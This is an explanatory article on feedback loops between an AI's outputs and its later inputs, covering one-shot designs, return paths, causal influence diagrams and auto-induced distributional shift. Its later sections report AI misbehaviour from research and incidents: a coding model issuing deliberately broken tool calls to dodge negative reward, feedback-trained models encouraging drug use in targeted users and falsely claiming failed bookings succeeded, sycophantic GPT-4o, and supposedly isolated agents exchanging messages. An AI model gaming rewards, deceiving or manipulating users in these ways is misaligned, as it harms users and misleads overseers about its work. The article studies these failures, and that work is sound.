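# Feedback loops between an AI's actions and its observations, and when acting once avoids them

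## The loop from action to observation, and what "one-shot" means

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes something in the world and that change affects the system's later input. Many AI systems operate in such loops. A recommender picks videos, people watch some of them, and the record of what they watched informs the next round of picks. A coding assistant runs a program, reads the error message and edits the program. These loops let a system correct its mistakes, but they also let it alter its own inputs, which can shift its behaviour over time, reward it for influencing what it sees, or favour some variants of it over others. One proposed way to avoid these effects is to build an AI that acts only once and never sees the result.

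### A thermostat and a timer

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and can be explained with a heated room. The *state of the world* is the room's actual temperature, plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as an open window or the cold outside. The *action* is switching the heater on or off. The *observation* is the sensor reading, which can differ from the room's actual temperature if the sensor hangs above the radiator.

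A thermostat turns a heater on or off by comparing the room's temperature with a set temperature. The heat changes the next reading, which affects whether the heater stays on. This is a *closed loop* because the system's actions affect what it later observes, and those observations affect what it does next. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning also changes the room's temperature, but it doesn't measure it, so the heater runs even on mild days. This is an *open loop* because the system acts without using observations of what its earlier actions did.

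The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* draws the same line, based on whether the controller uses a measurement of the output it controls. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, defines feedback more broadly, as any arrangement of two or more systems that influence each other. The broader definition suits AI better, because an AI's output often affects a crowd of people or a market, which has its own patterns of behavior.

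The Stanford lecture slides *Feedback control systems* give the example of a heated plate that should stay at 150°F. The designer assumes that the surroundings are at 70°F and that each watt of heating warms the plate by one degree, so the open-loop rule is to supply a constant 80 watts. If both assumptions hold and there is no other source of heat, the plate stays at exactly 150°F. It ends up 5 degrees too cold if the surroundings are at 65°F, 8 degrees too cold if each watt warms it by only 0.9 degrees, and 5 degrees too hot if another source adds 5 watts.

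The closed-loop version adds a sensor and adjusts the power by *k* watts for every degree of error:

P = 80 − k(T − 150)

Here P is the power and T the measured temperature. The remaining error equals the old error divided by 1 + αk, where α is the number of degrees per watt. With k = 9 and α = 1, an error of 5 degrees shrinks to half a degree, without anyone having to find out which assumption had failed. But FBSwiki notes that feedback can make a system unstable if the designer uses it badly, and that it carries the sensor's noise into the system's behaviour.

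Neither the thermostat nor the timer *learns*. The thermostat's rule never changes. If it used past temperature readings to estimate that the house takes forty minutes to warm up, and began heating earlier, it would be learning, because past observations would have changed its rule. A closed loop does not require learning, so an AI model can still be in one after its developers stop training it.

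### The agent-environment cycle

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, describes the same loop in different terms. The system is the *agent* and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. In the cycle that *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the agent receives an observation and a reward (a number that scores how things are going) and takes an action. The action changes the environment's state, the environment returns a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats.

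```
                 action
   AGENT  ------------------>  ENVIRONMENT
     ^                         (its state changes)
     |                              |
     +------------------------------+
          observation and reward
```

In general, the agent has access only to the observations and rewards, not to the state. This scheme covers many settings. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), for example, an action can be a keystroke or a mouse click, and an observation can be the pixels on a monitor. The environment is then likely to be far more complex than the agent.

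*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts this into a few exact lines, leaving rewards aside. A *history* is the sequence of everything done and seen so far:

h_t = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 … a_(t−1) o_t

An environment is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. Written this way, a closed loop needs two dependencies: later observations must depend on earlier actions, and later actions must depend on those observations. Remove either and the loop is gone. The timer ignores observations. A program that forecasts rain from satellite pictures uses observations all day long, but nothing it prints moves the clouds. (A program that forecasts traffic is in a different position, because drivers read the forecast and change their route.)

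The notation also covers a system that acts once. The system starts from the empty history h_0, emits a_0 and stops, so it never receives o_1. Anything its designers gave it beforehand, such as training data or a question, counts as part of how they built it.

The diagram simplifies real systems by showing only one arrow back to the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and strictly speaking, neither does any AI on a physical computer. The AI's output may come back to it through the arrow that the designers drew, or through a web page that someone scrapes for training data two years later.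 The analyst also has some choice about where the agent ends. With a robot, it usually makes sense to count even the motors as part of the environment.

### Three things people call feedback

Arguments about AI and feedback go wrong easily because the word covers three different processes.

*New observations within a run.* The system acts, observes the result and acts again, while its internal rule stays fixed. The thermostat does this. So does a language model that tries a command, reads the output and tries another, while its weights (the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts) stay the same.

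The results of an AI's actions can change the rule it follows if they are used to update its weights. Suppose a spam filter judges each message once, with no memory of the previous one. Within a run, it gets no information about the results of its verdict. But users rescue some messages from the spam folder, and every night the operator retrains the filter on those rescues, so its verdicts one day affect how it behaves the next.

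Suppose a company deploys two versions of a sales chatbot, each of which answers one question per customer. Neither version receives information about how its answers turned out, and nobody retrains them. After a month, the company selects the version that sold more and deletes the other. Neither program has changed, but the first month's results determined which one customers use in the second month.

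A system can have any one of these without the other two, as the examples do. A commercial AI assistant may well have all three: it reads tool results while it works, its developer trains on the logs, and the developer uses usage figures to decide which version to keep. A claim that a design "has no feedback" therefore needs to be checked against each process separately. For example, freezing the weights doesn't stop the system from making observations within a run, and wiping its memory between runs doesn't stop the nightly retraining.

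### Acting once

Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), defines a *one-shot AI* as a program that runs once, outputs one action, and then stops. Leake defines a *continuous AI* as a program that takes actions and makes observations over time, typically while learning about the world, including itself.

The definition of a one-shot AI doesn't limit how long the program computes before it answers or how large the answer is. A single action could be the word "yes" or a million lines of code. It could even be the code for a *successor system*, a second AI that the first one designs and somebody then runs.

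"One-shot" also has an unrelated meaning in everyday AI talk, where a "shot" is a worked example in the prompt. Miessler's personal glossary, *RAID (Real World AI Definitions)*, defines zero-shot prompting as asking an AI to do something without any examples, and multi-shot prompting as supplying several, so one-shot prompting supplies one. A chatbot given a one-shot prompt can still take five hundred actions and read the result of each.

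The essay *You Only Get One Shot* uses the phrase in another sense. It divides every agent into "actor-moments", each of which gets one opportunity to act before it becomes part of the world's history. Even a thermostat gets one shot at every moment in this sense, so the phrase here is a way of thinking about all agents and doesn't identify a kind of design.

*Myopic training* is easier to confuse with acting once, because both sound like ways to stop an AI from scheming about the future. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with rewards that arrive later as well as at once. Delayed consequences are a recurring theme of Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance. In the usual notation the learner tries to maximise

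r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. A system trained like this may still act a million times and observe the result each time. The restriction is on what training pays for, and the loop from action to observation stays where it was.

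The last confusion is between acting once and *planning over a short future*. A chess program that looks two moves ahead plans over a short future, but it acts and observes throughout the game. A one-shot AI can act only once and plan much further ahead. In Leake's example, the single action is a successor system meant to keep itself uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. A reviewer therefore can't infer from "one-shot" how far into the future an AI is trying to reach, or that its ambitions are limited.

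### The exchange between Leake and Ellen

The disagreement over whether acting once removes the loop surfaced in a comment thread. In June 2023, Remmelt Ellen argued in *The Control Problem* that no control method can safely contain the global feedback effects of self-sufficient learning machinery. The argument relied partly on substrate-needs convergence, the claim that the parts of a self-maintaining AI are selected for effects that keep such parts in existence. Leake replied in the comments.

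Leake held that a one-shot design has no loop from actions to observations, at least for the initial AI. Before it acts, that AI has enough leeway to make its single action (probably another AI) extremely robust.

Ellen replied that insisting there is no loop does not prove it, and that the burden of proof is on Leake. Ellen thinks an AI can stay aligned in a world too complex to model fully only if it keeps detecting and correcting its errors, which is a feedback loop. Ellen also thinks error-correcting code cannot do what Leake asks of it.

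Leake asked Ellen whether they meant the same loop, and Ellen confirmed that they did. Leake is right by definition on the narrow point, because a program that stops after one output has no later input. But the qualification "at least for the initial AI" matters a lot. If the output is a successor system that runs for centuries, the successor acts and observes like any continuous AI, and Ellen's objection is mostly about the successor. The thread leaves open whether anyone can build a first system that really does stop, and how much its stopping helps if the successor keeps running.

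### The order in which to judge a design

It makes sense for someone evaluating a specific design to start by finding the paths from the AI's actions to its observations, because they can't test a path's effects until they know it exists.

1. Find the return paths: every route by which an output can affect a later input, the training data, or the choice of which version runs next.
2. Check the incentives. Would the system score higher in training if it changed its own inputs?
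3. Estimate the drift, meaning the gradual change in behaviour or in the data that the loop causes without the designers intending it.
4. Consider selection. Do some variants persist or spread because of effects that no one chose them for?
5. If the design claims to be one-shot, test the conditions. Does the program run once and stop, and what does its output set going?
6. Weigh the cost of doing without correction. The open-loop heater in the Stanford slides can leave its plate at 142°F indefinitely, with nothing in the design to register that 150°F was the target.

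## Finding every path by which an output can come back

Designers usually know about the return paths they built on purpose. To find the rest, a reviewer can search from both ends.

The reviewer starts from the outputs and lists everything the system emits, including easily overlooked items such as logs and edits to files. For each item, they write down who or what reads it and what changes as a result, then follow the trail until it ends or reaches the system again. They also work from the inputs, listing everything the system reads, everything its developers train it on, and every figure its owners consult when deciding whether to keep it. They then ask who could have written each of these. If the system has web search, almost anyone could have written what it reads, including the system itself.

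### Six return paths

The shortest path runs through the context of the current run, the text the model has in front of it while it works, where an output can come back within seconds. The developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main interface as stateless. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the customer's own software returns earlier outputs to it by resending the whole conversation each time. An operator can cut this path by making a single call, with no earlier turns and no tools that return results mid-run. But Anthropic also has an optional beta feature that stores the conversation on its side until five minutes after the last request, so the application sends only new messages. A reviewer who inspects only what the application sends would miss the earlier outputs that the model still receives.

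An AI's output can return through stored memory after the run ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a directory of files that Claude can create, edit and read across conversations. The tool comes with an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else, so if an earlier session wrote those files, its output becomes input to the current one. The delay is the gap between sessions, which has no upper limit unless the operator sets one. Anthropic suggests periodically clearing files that have gone unread for a long time. This saves space but leaves the frequently read files, which probably have most of the effect on later sessions. The files are on the operator's own infrastructure, so the operator can cut the path by wiping them between sessions or refusing writes.

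Files and web pages that the system can both write and read, such as a wiki, a code repository or a notes field in a customer database, act as memory even if nobody has labelled them that way. The system may be able to read its edit as soon as it is saved, or only when a search index next updates. Removing either write or read permission removes this path. So does giving the system a copy of the page from before the system was deployed, as long as nobody refreshes the copy. These paths are easy to overlook because the text may not show where it came from. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that one agent's intermediate results can be stored and later retrieved by a different agent, which may have no information that an earlier run produced them.

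People also carry effects back, because they change after reading the output. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose posts alter a user's opinions, which then affect what the user clicks. When a system changes its own input distribution, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls this auto-induced distributional shift. The effect could return within a minute, if a user rephrases a question, or take years, if it depends on a change in political opinions. This path is the hardest to cut, because cutting it requires either that nobody reads the output, which defeats the purpose of most products, or that the people who read it never supply later inputs, ratings or training data.

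An AI's output can also come back through the data used for later training. The company Cursor uses this path deliberately. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and deploys a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough data for another round of training took two hours at most. When an output comes back through a scraped web page, the delay can be years.

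Freezing the weights or training only on data from before deployment cuts the training path. Filtering the logs is riskier. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Composer's output determined which records reached training, so the filter had become part of the return path. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

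The last path is the choice of which version stays in use. A model's outputs affect usage figures and ratings, which the company uses to choose between versions. It often does this through an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. This usually takes days or weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that involved both training data and version choice. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Its training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI launched it.

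OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed on their own. The case also shows the limits of the obvious way to break the loop, which is to choose between versions using fixed tests that no deployed version has influenced. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. The company found the problem by watching usage and user feedback for two days after the launch, and the rollback then took about 24 hours. Without any return path, the company would have found the problem later, if at all.

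These delays matter when someone plans a test. A one-week trial can't reveal an effect that needs a monthly training run to come back.

### Drawing the paths

A *causal influence diagram* can show all of this on one page. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws each decision as a square and each reward as a diamond. The remaining nodes stand for states of the world, such as a user's opinion or the text of a page. An arrow means that one node influences another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the system knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides.

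The diagram should include a path from X to Y if Y could change as a result of someone outside the system changing X by hand.

The diagram can't contain cycles, which seems awkward for drawing feedback loops. The solution is to give each moment its own nodes, so that a loop becomes a row. In text form, with square brackets for decisions, round ones for states and angle brackets for rewards, an edit that comes back through a help page looks like this:

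```
[edit 1] ---> (help page) . . . > [reply 2] ---> <score 2>
```

A return path to a later input is then any chain of arrows from one decision to information that a later decision uses. Whether the system has a reason to exploit the path is a separate question, and it depends on the reward. The recommender from *Agent Incentives* has this diagram:

```
[posts] ---------------------> <clicks>
   |                              ^
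   +-----> (user's opinion) ------+
```

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a node X by asking whether it would matter if the system could choose how to influence X separately from its decision's other effects. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy (a rule for choosing that earns the highest expected reward),

E[U_(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here U is the total reward and pa is the information available at the decision. U_(X_d) is the reward the system would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision *d*, while the actual decision kept all its other effects.

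They then prove a rule that needs no numbers. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through X, to a reward. Without a path from the decision to X, no decision can change X, and without a path from X to a reward, changing X can't change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram that has such a path, they construct an example with an incentive.

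If the diagram is correct, a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, because the influence along it could be tiny or could cancel out. The rule for intention is similar. *The Reasons that Agents Act (2024)* proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the system can't cause it.

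In the recommender, the user's opinion lies on a path to clicks, so the system may gain by changing it, for example because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from opinion to reward, and so removes the incentive to change the user's opinion. But if the model's training data already includes the effect of earlier posts on the user, the arrow is still there.

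But the posts still change the user's opinion, and the user brings that changed opinion back the next day, so removing the incentive leaves the return path in place. The definition excludes side effects by design, so a system may shift a node a great deal without having any incentive to. A reviewer should therefore look for return paths and incentives separately.

The reward belongs in the diagram even after training has finished. A frozen system no longer receives rewards, but in their 2019 paper Everitt and colleagues argue that it goes on acting as if it were optimising the reward it had in training, so the old incentives still help to predict its behaviour. (They also use a "twin" diagram, with a hypothetical second copy of the world, for question-answering systems.)

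The method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it works poorly when causal relationships change over time. The rule also covers only one decision, so a reviewer of a system that acts repeatedly has to analyze one decision at a time and treat the policy for later ones as fixed.

A diagram can also hide paths by grouping too much into one node. A standard diagram of reinforcement learning puts the whole state in a single node. If the mechanism that computes the reward gets its own node, the diagram shows a path from the system's action through that mechanism to the reward, and with it a possible incentive to tamper with the mechanism. A single node called "customer" can hide paths in the same way.

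### A support assistant with a fresh session for every ticket

A made-up company uses an AI assistant to answer support tickets. Each ticket opens a new session, in which the assistant reads the ticket and a shared help page, replies once, and can edit the page before the session closes. Every month the company fine-tunes the assistant (trains it further) on its logs, giving more weight to conversations that customers rated highly. A second version of the assistant handles half the tickets, and after six weeks the company will keep whichever version has the better satisfaction scores.

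| Return path | What carries the effect | Delay | With fresh sessions | What would cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the run | Transcript of earlier tickets | Seconds | Cut | The fresh session does |
| Stored memory | Nothing, while the memory feature is off | None | Absent from this design | Keeping the feature off |
| Shared help page | The assistant's saved edits | Minutes | Remains | No write access, or a copy from before launch |
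| People | Customers who read the replies or the page | Hours to months | Remains | Nothing practical while customers read them |
| Training data | Logs and ratings | Up to a month | Remains | Frozen weights, or only tickets from before launch |
| Version choice | Satisfaction scores | Six weeks | Remains | Choosing on a fixed set of old tickets |

The fresh session closes only one of the five paths. Even that path can reopen when a customer writes again by email and quotes the whole earlier exchange, which puts the old transcript inside a new ticket.

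Suppose the assistant adds a line to the help page that wrongly tells customers to clear their cookies before a refund. In its next session, the assistant reads the line and repeats it. Customers read it too, and start to mention cookies in their tickets. By the end of the month the logs are full of conversations in which the cookie advice came before a successful refund, and fine-tuning on them trains the assistant to give that advice. If somebody then corrects the page, the assistant may keep giving the advice because the mistake is now in its weights too. Cutting a path stops outputs from coming back along it in future, but doesn't undo the effects of those that already have.

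Sharing a help page also distorts the comparison between the two versions. Each works partly from the other's edits, so a good edit by one raises the other's scores and a bad edit lowers them.

The diagram also shows where to look for incentives. An edit changes the help page, the page changes what later customers expect, and their expectations affect the ratings that feed into fine-tuning. A line saying that replies usually take five days could raise satisfaction by lowering expectations, without improving the service. This path makes such an incentive possible, but the diagram alone doesn't show whether training would teach the assistant to use it.

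### Where the system ends

All of this depends on what counts as "the system". If each action belongs to a separate actor, as with the "actor-moments" in Oliver Sourbut's *You Only Get One Shot*, then a saved memory is something one actor leaves for the next, and the support assistant is a long series of one-shot AIs. But the whole deployment can also be treated as one continuous system, which has been editing its own help page for weeks.

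The same system can accurately be described as both one-shot and continuous, so the claim "this design is one-shot" is easy to defend but not very informative. A single call to a stateless language model fits the definition of a one-shot AI because the program takes in text, returns text, and stops. A short script that adds each output to the next input and calls the model again turns those calls into a continuous agent. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic had each session leave files for the next one, including a log of what it has finished and what remains, so that the project continues across sessions.

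Osogami runs into the same difficulty when he argues against regulating agents by how much computing they do per run, partly because it isn't clear what counts as a single run if its results can be stored and reused. Retraining an agent on its own successful plans also blurs the line between running and training. He would rather limit how many actions an agent takes autonomously. Applying that limit also requires deciding whether a session that starts by reading the previous session's log continues the old sequence of actions or begins a new one.

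The sensible boundary for a review is the largest arrangement that the safety claim is supposed to cover. If the claim is about a deployment, the boundary includes the script, the shared files and the retraining. Widening the boundary makes some return paths internal, but they still exist and need checking. What starts the next call also matters. If a script starts it automatically, the calls form a chain. If a person reads the output and decides whether to continue, the path runs through that person, who may stop it or may soon be approving everything.

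The separation between runs also needs checking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages around the time of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their report for the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

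A diagram of that deployment with no arrows between the agents would have matched the intended design but been wrong. Leaving out an arrow therefore requires evidence, just as drawing one does. One simple test is to put a unique, harmless phrase into the output of one run and search for it later in the inputs of other runs and in the training data. If the phrase turns up, there is a return path. If it doesn't, the test has ruled out only word-for-word copying during the period searched. The output could still affect later inputs indirectly, for example through a customer who reads the reply and changes their mind.

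## Checking whether training rewards the system for changing its own inputs

We can't tell from the diagram of the support assistant whether training would teach it to lower customers' expectations, because that depends on which actions get credit when ratings rise. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this problem in their 2020 paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes a system causes in its own input distribution.

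A news recommender can shift its own inputs in two ways. Its picks may drive some readers away, which changes who is left to click (*covariate shift*), and they may change what a given reader likes to click on (*concept shift*). Both shifts are auto-induced, meaning that the system's own actions cause them. A crash predictor that learned from summer data will do badly on snowy roads, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor doesn't cause the snow.

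Designers sometimes want a system to cause such a shift. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make the driver brake, which prevents the crash it predicted. But a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by modelling readers better or by making them more predictable. The score rewards both and doesn't show which one happened, though the designers wanted the first.

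A harmful shift doesn't prove that training paid for it. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that trusted the rating and eased off would endanger those patients, and would also make the model's predictions less accurate. The model gains nothing from that shift, so it is an accident. (Inputs can also drift through ordinary retraining, with no incentive involved.)

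### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to run together when they say that a system "has an incentive" to do something.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

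If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the unpredictable ones. This incentive stays hidden if the training algorithm scores each recommendation only on the click that follows, because a reader's departure next week doesn't affect any score. An outer loop (a process that tunes or selects whole learners by their results) may still reveal the incentive, because it compares learners after their readers have come and gone. Even then, the learner may not act on it, perhaps because it's too hard to work out which articles make people leave.

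Hiding incentives is common in machine learning. A model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test away from it. The incentive remains and would matter again if the test leaked. Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give the system a reason to preserve them. This is often for the best, since people should be free to change their minds after reading a good argument.

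A reviewer who sees no manipulation can't conclude that the incentive is hidden, because the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to learn it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the main test, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against itself one step earlier. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and its previous one.

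| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more on the current step, whatever it did before, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a step, one that alternates averages −0.25, and one that always cooperates averages 0. If the next reward has weight γ, cooperating gives up 0.5 now and gains γ on the next step, so it is worthwhile when γ is above 0.5.

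The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because an agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face next, which myopic training was supposed to rule out.

A second test does the same for prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and is scored by its squared error. Zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Guessing *c* instead of zero adds *c*² to the expected error, so a guess just above 0.5 raises the error by a little over 0.25 now and reduces it later.

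Plain myopic learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common outer loop that runs many learners side by side, scores them at a fixed interval, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly nudges settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the myopic rule inside each learner stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed both tests. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, which let the outer loop intervene more often.

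### Two ways around a myopic learner

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners it selects. After ten steps, a cooperator is in a better situation than a defector, so an outer loop that evaluates learners at that point will favour the cooperator. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one, as the explanation predicts.

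But population-based training produced cooperation even when it scored the learners after every step, so there must be a second mechanism. It is the correlation between a learner's current action and its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit.

The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and score 0. One of them starts to defect and scores 0.5 because it had cooperated earlier, so the outer loop, which compares only single-step scores, copies it over a second agent. At the next step the original defector scores −0.5, while the new copy scores 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. One step later, by the payoff table, both defectors score −0.5 and the three cooperators still score 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over the defectors.

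This mechanism doesn't need an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would correctly prefer to defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move mostly gets the rewards for two cells of the table, −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. The estimates can then end up nearly equal. Whenever the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches to defecting, receives a series of −0.5 rewards, and switches back.

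With γ at zero and no outer loop, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of the 5 runs that the paper plots first, and mostly cooperated in 10 of the 30 runs in the full set. In some of these runs, it was still cooperating after 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to set up the start by hand, putting the agent in the cooperative state with a made-up memory of having defected and earned −0.5. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner that gives no weight to the future can act as if it did, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen on its own.

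### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests are tiny, so Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network trained only to predict clicks chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much the top article interested them. Their interest in its topic goes up either way, because repeated exposure makes claims seem more believable.

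Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and made the mix of readers using the site change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of only one type of reader.

Shift occurs in this simulation whatever the recommender does, because the researchers wrote it into the rules. They claim that the outer loop increased it. A recommender that learns faster could move its readers faster for that reason alone, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop still caused more shift than the plain ones, but below that level they caused less. The researchers think only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive, which would mean that a test on a weak model can be falsely reassuring. Their explanation seems plausible,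 but it rests on one crude simulation, and the pattern held only when the audience started out roughly evenly mixed and changed faster than individual interests did.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner in that copy, which raises a competitor's score instead of its own.

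In the unit tests, this brought cooperation down to near the normal level, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. It failed in the news simulation, where it didn't noticeably reduce the shift that came with population-based training, and it hindered learning when there was no outer loop. The researchers put this down to the copies growing apart, so that good behaviour in one was no longer good in another. Real deployments would probably have the same problem, and a company with one user base would first have to find separate copies of it.

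### Training on what users like

Developers now train language models on the reactions of the people who use them, so the question has moved out of toy environments.

In the cleanest experiment on real users, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot reply would get a heart emoji, and used the prediction as part of the chatbot's reward. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and randomly assigned users to them. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

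The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart when they sign off, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The goodbyes increased with the weight on hearts, and little else differed between the versions, so the chatbot was almost certainly pursuing an incentive. But the incentive was to win the next heart, which didn't require changing anybody. Ending the conversation early even gives up the chance of later hearts. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the chatbot defected, as a myopic learner should.

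A developer that trains on immediate reactions lets a later result influence its choice of reward if it picks those reactions by how well they correlate with retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users still being active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate at which a new user gave hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The researchers also suggest exploring retention itself as a training signal.

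Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found much more harmful behaviour with simulated users. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on conversations of one or two turns and trained the model on them. A model that began with ordinary safety training learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rated such encouragement highly.

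The best evidence that this was an incentive comes from a version in which only 2% of the users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their profiles and gave everyone else sensible advice. If the harmful advice had been a general side effect of training, both groups should have received it. The behaviour also shifted when the researchers blocked one form of it. In a booking task, a model had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. When a second model filtered those conversations out of the training data, the first learned to talk users out of booking instead.

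Most of these tricks exploit users as they already are, but one task comes closer to auto-induced shift. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice. If they go ahead, they enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so it was changing the person who would rate it. The reward arrived a turn after the advice, and a horizon of two turns was enough for the model to learn this. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, and all their users were language models.

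They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. If so, training may well have revealed the longer-term incentive without the system learning to pursue it, so the result is not evidence that long horizons are safe. Standard tests might also have missed the harm, since the harmful models often scored about as well as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

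### The GPT-4o update

The reward for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also included user ratings. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. So far this resembles the hearts, because a flattering reply gets its thumbs-up at once, without the user having to change.

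The choice between versions worked on a longer timescale. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful of them on users. OpenAI released one known internally as HH. According to four employees, users had preferred its replies and had been more likely to come back to it daily.

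Daily return is measured after the conversation, so selecting on it can reward a model for making people attached to it. The release was therefore a single step of an outer loop, but that doesn't show that the step taught the model to make people attached. Users also liked HH's replies in the moment, so HH might have won without the return figures, and the staff who investigated blamed the weight that training had put on exchanges users liked. Meta had a comparison version trained without the ratings, but there was none here. The evidence supports the conclusion that the model pursued an incentive to please users. An incentive to *change* users was probably present too, but nobody has shown that the model pursued it.

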